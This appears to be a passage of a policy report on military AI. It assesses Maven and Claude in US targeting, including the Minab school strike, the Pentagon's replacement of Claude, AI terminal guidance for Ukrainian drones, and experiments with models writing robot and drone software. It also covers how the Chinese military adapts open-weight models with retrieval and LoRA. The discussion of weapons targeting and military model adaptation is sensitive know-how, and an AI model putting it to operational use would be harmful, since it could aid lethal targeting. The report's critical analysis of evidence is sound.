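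Claude was not responsible for the figure, though readers could get that impression from The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which repeats it. Probasco did her research between June 2023 and February 2024, before Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024. She describes computer vision, combined sensor data and software that passes requests up the chain of command, but no language model. A general from the corps gave much the same description in August 2024. According to MeriTalk (2024), he said the exercise at first meant using machine learning to identify possible targets and then passing them digitally "to a shooter".

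However, Scale AI (2023) announced in May 2023 that it was installing another language model on a classified network for the corps, to help planners with too much to read. Some members of the targeting cell may have used it, but nothing suggests that they did. Language models probably contributed little or nothing to the result. By the time Claude's arrival was announced, officials were also trying out Defense Llama, which Scale AI had adapted from a Meta model, on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Claude was still the first language model from a frontier laboratory on these networks.

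The factor of 100 is weak evidence. It compares an exercise and a war that were twenty years apart, and sensors and communications improved greatly in that time, regardless of Maven. Probasco does not say what "performance" meant, how many targets each cell handled or how many mistakes it made. The headcount also depends on who is counted as part of a cell, and the 20 people relied on software that dozens of companies maintained. Maven plausibly still saved a great deal of labour, because so much of the old work was copying information from one system to another.

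An unnamed NGA official gives the only published estimate of how much computer vision and language models each speed up targeting. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, the official says that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, a job that used to take 100 minutes would take 10 with computer vision and 2 with both, so computer vision would save 90 minutes and language models another 8.

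Nobody outside the government can check either number. The official doesn't specify the task, the error rate or how the times were measured, and the NGA, which produced Maven's computer-vision models at the time, had an interest in them looking good. The split may also be misleading because the gains are not independent. The language model is used partly to find patterns in what computer vision has detected, so it would save much less time without those detections.

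### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *The Decoder*, citing the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, reported that Maven, which includes Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, based on stocks and how well each had worked on similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

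These reports describe the whole system and do not specify which parts were Claude's work. The coordinates, for example, most likely came from sensors and databases, because a language model has to be given a building's location. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the work, Claude was critical for sorting through very large amounts of information. Sorting information is a more modest job than choosing targets, but it could be very useful in a war with hundreds of reports an hour.

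CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Sankar has an incentive to give a large number, but he made a much smaller claim in March. He said in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that the daily number of strikes was "more than twice" that of earlier conflicts of this scale. The two may be comparing against different wars, and neither gives a calculation.

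The number of strikes also depends on factors other than software, such as how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Three weeks into the war, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*. Maven had not become slower, but the forces had presumably used up the fixed sites they had listed in advance, and perhaps also some of their missiles. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how well Maven had performed.

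In October Sankar made a much stronger claim about planning. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports him saying that a plan for 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour working days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, so the improvement would be a thousandfold. But four hours for 1,000 strikes is only about 14 seconds per strike, too little time for anyone to check a target. The claim can only be true of assembling the plan, with other people verifying the targets before or afterwards, and the four-hour figure doesn't include their time.

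### The school in Minab

On the first day, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest reconstruction is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies heavily on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

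The US record of the site was almost certainly wrong. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's records still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. UN investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

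Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images of that age should have shown the new walls, so the images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting systems warned of outdated records for some Iranian targets. Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two of CNN's sources said this decision, made to save time, directly contributed to the strike on the school.

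Officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave the software a larger role. They said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg could both be true, but they suggest different remedies. Better software would have made little difference if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead anyway. But if the warnings were in a database and never appeared on the Maven screen, the scaffolding badly needed a connection between the two.

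The officials say the site went into Maven with many others and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Nobody has shown that Claude, or any other language model, handled the record. It is also unknown whether an algorithm raised the school's priority, or whether officers using the older tools would have noticed the mistake. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that nobody had adequately updated the record after the site changed. The Pentagon's report might settle some of these questions, but it was still unpublished in September 2026.

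AI may also have contributed indirectly, because it sped up work on target lists while checks for civilians did not speed up in the same way. Before the war, staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list work that had once taken hours. Faster targeting, like the faster planning in DASH-2, leaves more to check, but the Pentagon had cut the staff who check targets for civilians. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg could not establish that a review would have caught the error.

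The case also shows the limits of adding more data. Maven combined more than 150 inputs, but the information that mattered was in a note in a system outside the main database. A better model would not have helped if it never received the note, though it might have compared the record with a recent satellite image if somebody had built that check. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for contradictions, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The company did this within about seven months, so technical limits probably had not prevented it from doing so earlier.

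### Replacing Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's military use. The Pentagon would keep Maven but replace the model inside it. This created a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons that still allows a comparison. In the notation of the second section, the relevant difference is P(new model, Maven) − P(Claude, Maven).

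At first, the people involved expected replacing Claude in Maven to be difficult. The system contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Prompts that work well with one model often work less well with another, so they need retesting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that integrating a model with the secure networks takes a lot of work, so "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

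By 10 September Michael sounded much more relaxed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and multiple sources said Claude was part of Maven.

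Maven's main functions may have moved off Claude by the summer while some users or contractors kept it for particular tasks, or Michael may have exaggerated. The replacement therefore took between a few months and just over seven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, saw the delay as a sign that these models "are not just plug and play".

On 11 October Sankar said that the Pentagon had completed the replacement with no operational impact. According to Stan, it now used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers could choose among them. Much of the work in 2026 may therefore have gone into making Maven accept several models, work that Palantir will not have to repeat for the next one.

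Neither Michael nor Sankar gave any measurements. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, and a new model from one company may beat an older one from another simply because it is newer. The war had also changed between February and September, so even a count of targets per day would not isolate the effect of replacing Claude. To isolate it, someone would have to give Claude and its replacements the same set of past intelligence reports and compare their answers, and any such test is probably secret.

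The replacement does support part of Tabarrok's view. The Pentagon kept the scaffolding, which had taken years to build, and bought different models to put inside it. This shows that Maven did not depend on Claude in particular. However, most of the new models came from other leading American laboratories, so the episode does not show that Maven would work as well with a much weaker model. It also does not show that the language model was unimportant. The *Washington Post* reported in March that if Anthropic's chief executive told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. This suggests that officials did not think they could manage without it.

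### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees encounter language models through a much simpler system, GenAI.mil. The department introduced this website in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The site can hold sensitive but unclassified information, and its makers intend the ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Little of this is militarily relevant in the sense used so far, but the site shows what happens when an organisation gets capable models with few connections to its own systems.

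An anonymous official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections, saying that it had no interface for other programs to call its models, that it could not work inside the official's inbox, and that "I can't build agents".

The explanation is plausible, because a person without those connections has to copy text in and out of a chat window. But the twelvefold difference does not measure scaffold gain, because it is one person's impression rather than a timed test, and the model differed too. GenAI.mil had never offered Claude, because the dispute with Anthropic ended plans to add it. The tasks may also have differed, since the official presumably could not take sensitive documents home.

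Other evidence suggests that some people could build agents. A Navy photograph from 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Vincent published the complaint, shows members of the GenAI.mil task force in Hawaii teaching sailors to build them. The ChatGPT version also lets users make "custom GPTs", which are copies of the chatbot with saved instructions for a repeated task, such as filling out travel forms. The official may not have had access to these features, or may have meant something more ambitious by "agent". A chatbot with saved instructions still needs someone to paste in an email, whereas an agent with access to the inbox could read the email, find the relevant file and draft a reply. Any official count of agents would be of little use unless officials specified which kind they had counted.

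## Armed drones and what they need besides a model

Maven and GenAI.mil are software, so connecting them to more data or programs can make them more useful. An armed drone also needs an aircraft, and its software has to keep working when the radio link fails. Most of the millions of drones that Russia and Ukraine build each year are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and crash into their targets. Some now contain AI, usually a small vision network rather than a frontier model.

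### Limits on weight, power and radio

A drone could send its video to a frontier model in a data centre and receive commands in return, but enemy jamming often cuts the link near the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment. The jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control during the final approach. Hills and buildings also block radio, and even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, in which a truck driving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres. A model in a data centre would have the same link delay as a human pilot, plus its own computing time.

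The alternative is to run the model on the drone, where chips and batteries add weight that could have gone to fuel or explosives. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions. Models that reason before they answer take far longer than a battle allows. Larger aircraft have more room, and Steckler thinks the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft that Anduril is building to accompany fighter jets, could probably be equipped with the necessary computing power and sensors. The weight problem therefore mainly affects small, expendable drones.

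Ukrainian developers deal with it by training small models for single tasks. A defence ministry team found that several specialised models, each trained on footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were much more accurate than one general model. Small models can also process 30 video frames a second on a cheap chip, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine started from publicly available models and retrained them on its own combat data. Anyone can download the same models, so a rival's main difficulty is getting the other things an armed drone needs.

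Separate low-level software, called a flight controller, sends commands to the motors and keeps a drone level even when the pilot does nothing. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), a paper on an AI-generated control station for drones, suggests that AI may not yet be ready to write this software from scratch. That matters little in practice, because engineers can use free autopilot software such as ArduPilot, as the Ukrainian company ZIR System does.

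### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance is software that flies a drone through its final approach. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target such as a truck in the video and flips a switch. One onboard algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame, while another steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction earlier in the flight, so the drone can cross a jammed area before the pilot looks for a target.

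The added hardware is small and inexpensive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module of a camera, a small computer and software cost about $50 to $100, though Steckler later gives a price of $300 per drone. ZIR's module is about the size of a bar of soap, but fitting it to a new drone design takes several weeks to a month because each drone needs manual adjustments.

The best available public figures on what such software achieves come from CSIS:

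| Type of mission | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions, according to operators | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% |
| General estimate without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| General estimate with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

The last two rows imply an uplift of about 60 percentage points. CSIS describes this as making success three to four times more likely, which fits a starting rate of 20%. From 10%, success would be seven or eight times more likely. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the increase would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so the benefit depends a lot on who would otherwise be flying. CSIS also says that units may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a 12% rate means about eight drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means 1.3. However, both sets of figures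 may come from the same interviews, so their agreement may not be independent evidence.

CSIS doesn't say how many flights the 70–80% figure is based on or define success precisely, and it offers no controlled comparison. Some of the people it interviewed build these systems and have an interest in making them look good. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year, and commanders may have given them to better units or used them on easier targets. Success also seems to mean reaching the target rather than destroying it. CSIS says operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may strike a tank without hitting a vulnerable part. Steckler was still citing these figures in August 2026, which suggests that nobody had published better ones. A large gain is plausible because the software deals directly with jamming and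 delay, but its size is very uncertain.

The software has not replaced pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025 and was still recruiting, and Steckler says that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one pilot. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, but soldiers told Steckler that FPV pilots need about three months to become minimally effective. Both can be true if the shorter training covers only the automated functions. A person still has to get the drone to the right area, tell a working tank from a wreck or an inflatable decoy, and decide to attack.

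### Combat footage

An onboard vision model learns to recognise tanks from many pictures in which people have marked them. Ukraine's main collection of labelled images began in 2022, when volunteers gathered video from fixed cameras along major roads and labelled the Russian vehicles in it. After Russia withdrew from the north, its vehicles no longer moved freely past the cameras, and the models trained on this video lost much of their value. The team, which later became the Avengers group in the defence ministry, turned to drone footage, which was harder to use because the height, angle and picture quality varied widely.

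Labelling the training data required more people than the ministry had, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep their work consistent, the Avengers team wrote common rules that cover details such as resolution and season. It also built a test collection, which might show a tank in different colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The test material is kept out of the training collection, so a model can't score well by memorising training pictures.

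The platform now holds 5 million labelled frames, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, and takes in about 100,000 drone video feeds a month, according to DroneXL (2026). A drone maker can request footage that matches its camera and flight altitude, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system without receiving the sensitive data. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a second platform, built with Palantir, with daylight and thermal images of flying targets that companies use to train interceptors against Shahed attack drones.

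Ukraine also uses the footage in diplomacy. The Independent reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, called the country's data a "card" in negotiations. In March 2026 he offered allies the chance to train models on it, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). The Record reports that Germany made an agreement in April. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the Avengers platform. Britain might use the data to identify targets and support decisions, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026).

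This is a good example of the kind of input Tabarrok has in mind, since Ukraine can give Britain access and exclude Russia. But keeping the archive from Russia probably achieves little, because Russia can film the same war itself. The archive is most valuable to countries that have not recently fought a similar war. ZIR trained its model on open-source data and says the model can recognise infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, so even these countries could start without the archive. The data also go out of date, so a partner that received one copy and no updates would gradually fall behind. For example, when a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for aircraft, needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the system.

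Having a lot of equipment does not guarantee usable data. The manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for supplying trusted AI, said in 2024 that its data were scattered and unlabelled. A Navy technology chief said that warships were saving only a tiny share of the data they produced.

### Components, factories and units in the Carnegie study

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to military AI in the United States into eight categories: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of missions. Autonomous drones face all eight. Like a planning tool, they have to win officers' trust and pass tests, but they also need a battery factory and a place to launch from. Steckler therefore ranks drones among the hardest cases and suggests that the Pentagon treat them as a "pacing challenge",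 one that prepares the way for other uses of AI. The evidence, drawn from interviews, public records and Steckler's own service, shows convincingly that these obstacles exist but does not measure how much delay each one causes.

Getting parts is a serious obstacle for American drone manufacturers, who depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market, and US rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer claims that these limits make building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive", though that is probably not typical. American labour also costs more. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

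The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into several of these problems. It began in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed slow contracting and a selection committee that may have lacked technical expertise, purchasing problems that a better AI model would not have solved. The Switchblade had also struggled against jamming in Ukraine because its early testing had not prepared it for such conditions.

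One counterexample is LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. So the United States can field a simple drone quickly, although Steckler says it is unclear how many SpektreWorks could make.

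A force can also receive drones and hardly use them. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with an older reconnaissance drone, the Shadow. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, and busy helicopter crews had little attention to spare for it. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the arrangement until 2025, partly because officers had more to gain from reporting success than from admitting failure. Replicator repeated part of this mistake by sending units new drones without new doctrine for how to fight with them.

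Steckler expects a major war to remove the political obstacles first and to speed up purchasing and testing. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in as little as two weeks. One soldier said of failures, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach works for cheap drones with a human pilot, but an expensive autonomous aircraft that might attack friendly troops needs much more testing. Countries at war also cannot quickly build up a supply of motors, batteries and simple chips, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them.

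China already has the drone industry that the United States lacks, so keeping an AI model from China would not remove its large advantage in production.

### Project Fetch

People did all of this work, and AI may be able to do some of it. In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could help beginners work with robots (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it.

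The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and retrieve the ball by itself. Much of this work was integration, in this report's terms.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The internet offered several methods for doing this, along with some wrong advice. The other team believed some of that advice, rejected the easiest method, and connected only after the organisers gave it a hint. But the team without Claude was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's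 position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Its robot could find the ball and push it around, but neither team programmed a full retrieval.

With only one team in each condition, the experiment can't separate Claude's effect from ordinary differences between the two groups. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without Claude more than it would have slowed people used to working without AI. But the hint helped that team, which narrowed the gap. Half the time is therefore only a rough indication of the uplift.

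In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up from June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy report a much larger change. They gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same programming tasks with no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
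| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials, 2026 | under 10 minutes |

Before the first experiment, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a better model rather than better scaffolding, although Anthropic does not say what harness it used for that check. The company had made no special effort to improve the model's robotics, so this ability, like hacking, seems to have come from general progress.

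Opus 4.7 still could not retrieve the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People using a hand controller did better because they could see the ball drift and correct the next movement. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed a successful retrieval. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and scaffolding. They did not test low-level control of the robot's motors.

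### AI that writes drone software

A similar experiment with a drone comes closer to military work. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which a model has to program a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The test has five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photo, and following them. Andon Labs staff wrote software with the help of coding agents to set a standard for each part. Andon Labs tested 15 models without giving Anthropic access to the benchmark.

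Claude Fable 5, the best of them, reached the standard at least once in ten simulations on four of the five parts, but its average reached the standard on only three. It was poor at building the map, where the best score was about 47% of the standard. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' own software did, but it could not get from room to room and flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone flew slowly in a single office, and nobody tried to hide from it or jam it. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, so later models may already do better.

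Limits on weight and power keep a frontier model from running on a small drone, but it can still help develop one. Fable, for example, could write software for the drone in advance. A general model could presumably also help engineers label footage or adapt a guidance module to a new aircraft, which takes ZIR several weeks. The Avengers team already used AI models to help with labelling. Simulation also speeds up development, and Andon Labs used it to run far more trials than it could have flown.

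But simulation works best for conditions that developers can describe beforehand, and opponents will look for ones the developers didn't anticipate. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Collecting pictures of a new disguise still requires flying a drone over the battlefield. None of these experiments tested whether AI could design a motor, run a factory or train a unit. Anthropic notes that controlling existing hardware is much easier than designing and building new hardware.

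Faster programming shortens a project less when the other work takes longer. Suppose AI made programming 20 times faster. A 24-month project to field a new drone, with four months of programming and the rest spent on purchasing, production, testing and training, would still take about 20 months. A three-month project with two months of programming, which is closer to Ukrainian practice, would take about five weeks. On these assumptions, AI helps most where a force already has parts, a production line and units that know how to use the drones.

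## Open-weight models in rival militaries

Ukraine's drone makers started from vision models that anyone can download, and a rival of the United States can do the same with language models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on an isolated network, which prevents the kind of monitoring that exposed GTG-1002. The best-documented case is China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It can use strong Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but it has to add the military scaffolding itself.

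It is hard to tell how far rival militaries have got with open-weight models. A research paper can show that a prototype works, and a tender can show demand for a product, but neither shows that soldiers use these systems.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT was a widely noticed early example. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They built ChatBIT by adapting Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions about military decisions. Their version of Llama had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a network. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports that they retrained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

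Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was able to do, and an expert doubted that so little data had added much. That doubt is reasonable if the researchers hoped to teach the model much about war, but 100,000 examples are plenty to teach it which terms to use and how to set out an answer. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once it had published the weights. The Llama model behind ChatBIT is now long out of date, and the PLA no longer needs a foreign model.

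### How a small team adapts a model

Armed forces usually adapt civilian models because building their own would cost too much. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, adds that civilian models would be far ahead by the time a purpose-built military one was ready.

Suppose five people want a model to answer questions about foreign radars from 10,000 technical documents. They copy the weights onto a server with no outside connection and split the documents into short passages. A small network turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. When an analyst asks about a radar's range, the software converts the question into a list too, finds the passages with the closest lists, and adds them to the request for the model to use in its answer. This technique, called *retrieval*, doesn't change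 the model, so the team can update the system by replacing a document.

Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage or the passage is wrong. Recorded Future (2025), a firm that analyses security threats, thinks the PLA is probably worried that foreign services will use AI to plant convincing false material in the public sources PLA analysts read.

Even with the right passages, the model may misread military abbreviations or answer in an unhelpful format. Light retraining can correct this. The team collects example questions with good answers and adjusts the model until its own answers resemble them. Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many teams use a cheaper method called LoRA. It leaves each large table of weights, W, as it is and adds a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

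W′ = W + BA

LoRA adapts a model by training two small matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix, which stays fixed. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If one small matrix has 8 columns and the other has 8 rows, the team trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) mentions MilChat, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that its developers adapted using LoRA and military data. MilChat gives personnel information about enemy equipment without a network connection.

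The hardware needed is modest too. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two of Nvidia's H100 chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use DeepSeek and Qwen models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters in electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report finding the request in PLA procurement documents. US export controls cover the H100, but sixteen are far easier to obtain through an intermediary than the many thousands needed to train a frontier model.

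### A Chinese system with and without its scaffolding

Zhang and Li work for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. They built a system that writes reports on simulated battles between a red and a blue side, and they published how much scaffolding improved its performance, which Chinese military developers rarely do. For the simplest report, the system assesses one battle from a few summary figures. For harder ones, it reconstructs events from many files of raw data, or compares several versions of a battle to suggest better equipment settings.

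With the plain set-up, the model received the data and wrote the report. With the scaffolding, it worked through a series of smaller tasks, checked its own answers, and used separate programs to calculate hit rates and draw charts. The developers didn't retrain the models. Three people scored the reports out of 10, and these are their average scores across all five types of report:

| Open-weight model | Plain set-up | With scaffolding | Scaffold gain |
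|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

Switching from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one added about half a point, roughly a third of the gain from scaffolding. The smallest model with scaffolding also outscored the largest without it. The gain from scaffolding depended on the difficulty of the report. For the smaller Qwen model, it was 0.4 points on the simplest type and 1.8 on a type that combined several battles.

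However, the scoring favoured the scaffolding. Layout and completeness each counted for 20% of the mark, so a system with a chart-drawing program had an advantage regardless of the quality of its analysis. Zhang and Li don't say whether the judges knew which system had written each report. Three chatbots also scored the reports and gave a similar result, but their scores may reflect the same features.

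The scaffolding is ordinary software, and a competent team elsewhere could write something similar. Zhang and Li built it with LangChain, a free software library, and each report took one to five minutes. They also had cleaner data than a real headquarters would, because a simulation records every event accurately and in a consistent format.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A request like this is good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence that anyone could supply it.

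Procurement requests that name particular language models became common in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens in six months. Reuters separately found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement site posts each day, though most of the others presumably concern ordinary supplies.

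Some of the requests are for office work, such as translation and drafting documents, while others are plainly for fighting. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for a DeepSeek system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and another for a hacking practice range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a congressional investigation found a notice dated 10 July containing the same two phrases, so this request and the notice may concern the same project. The investigators did not identify a real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

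Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found, but that may not be typical of the PLA's AI purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's CSET, covers 2,857 contract awards and finds that state companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead. Perhaps private firms adopt new models faster, while the older contractors keep the work that needs access to weapons and secret data.

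The procurement record is incomplete and could understate or overstate what rival militaries can do. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, which probably cover the most important systems. The requests they did collect are no longer online, and they left out citations because the documents are sensitive, so readers can't easily check them. In 2025 Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products it came across, and warned that patents don't necessarily describe working technology (The Jerusalem Post). It also found a tender for robot dogs but could not tell whether anyone had fulfilled it (Taipei Times, 2025).

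### What the PLA appears to be using

The firmest reports of actual use describe fairly mundane tasks. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, as saying that his team was using DeepSeek. MP-IDSA mentions reports that the PLA has also put DeepSeek into hospitals and training programmes. These uses may save a lot of time, but most fall outside this report's definition of a militarily relevant capability.

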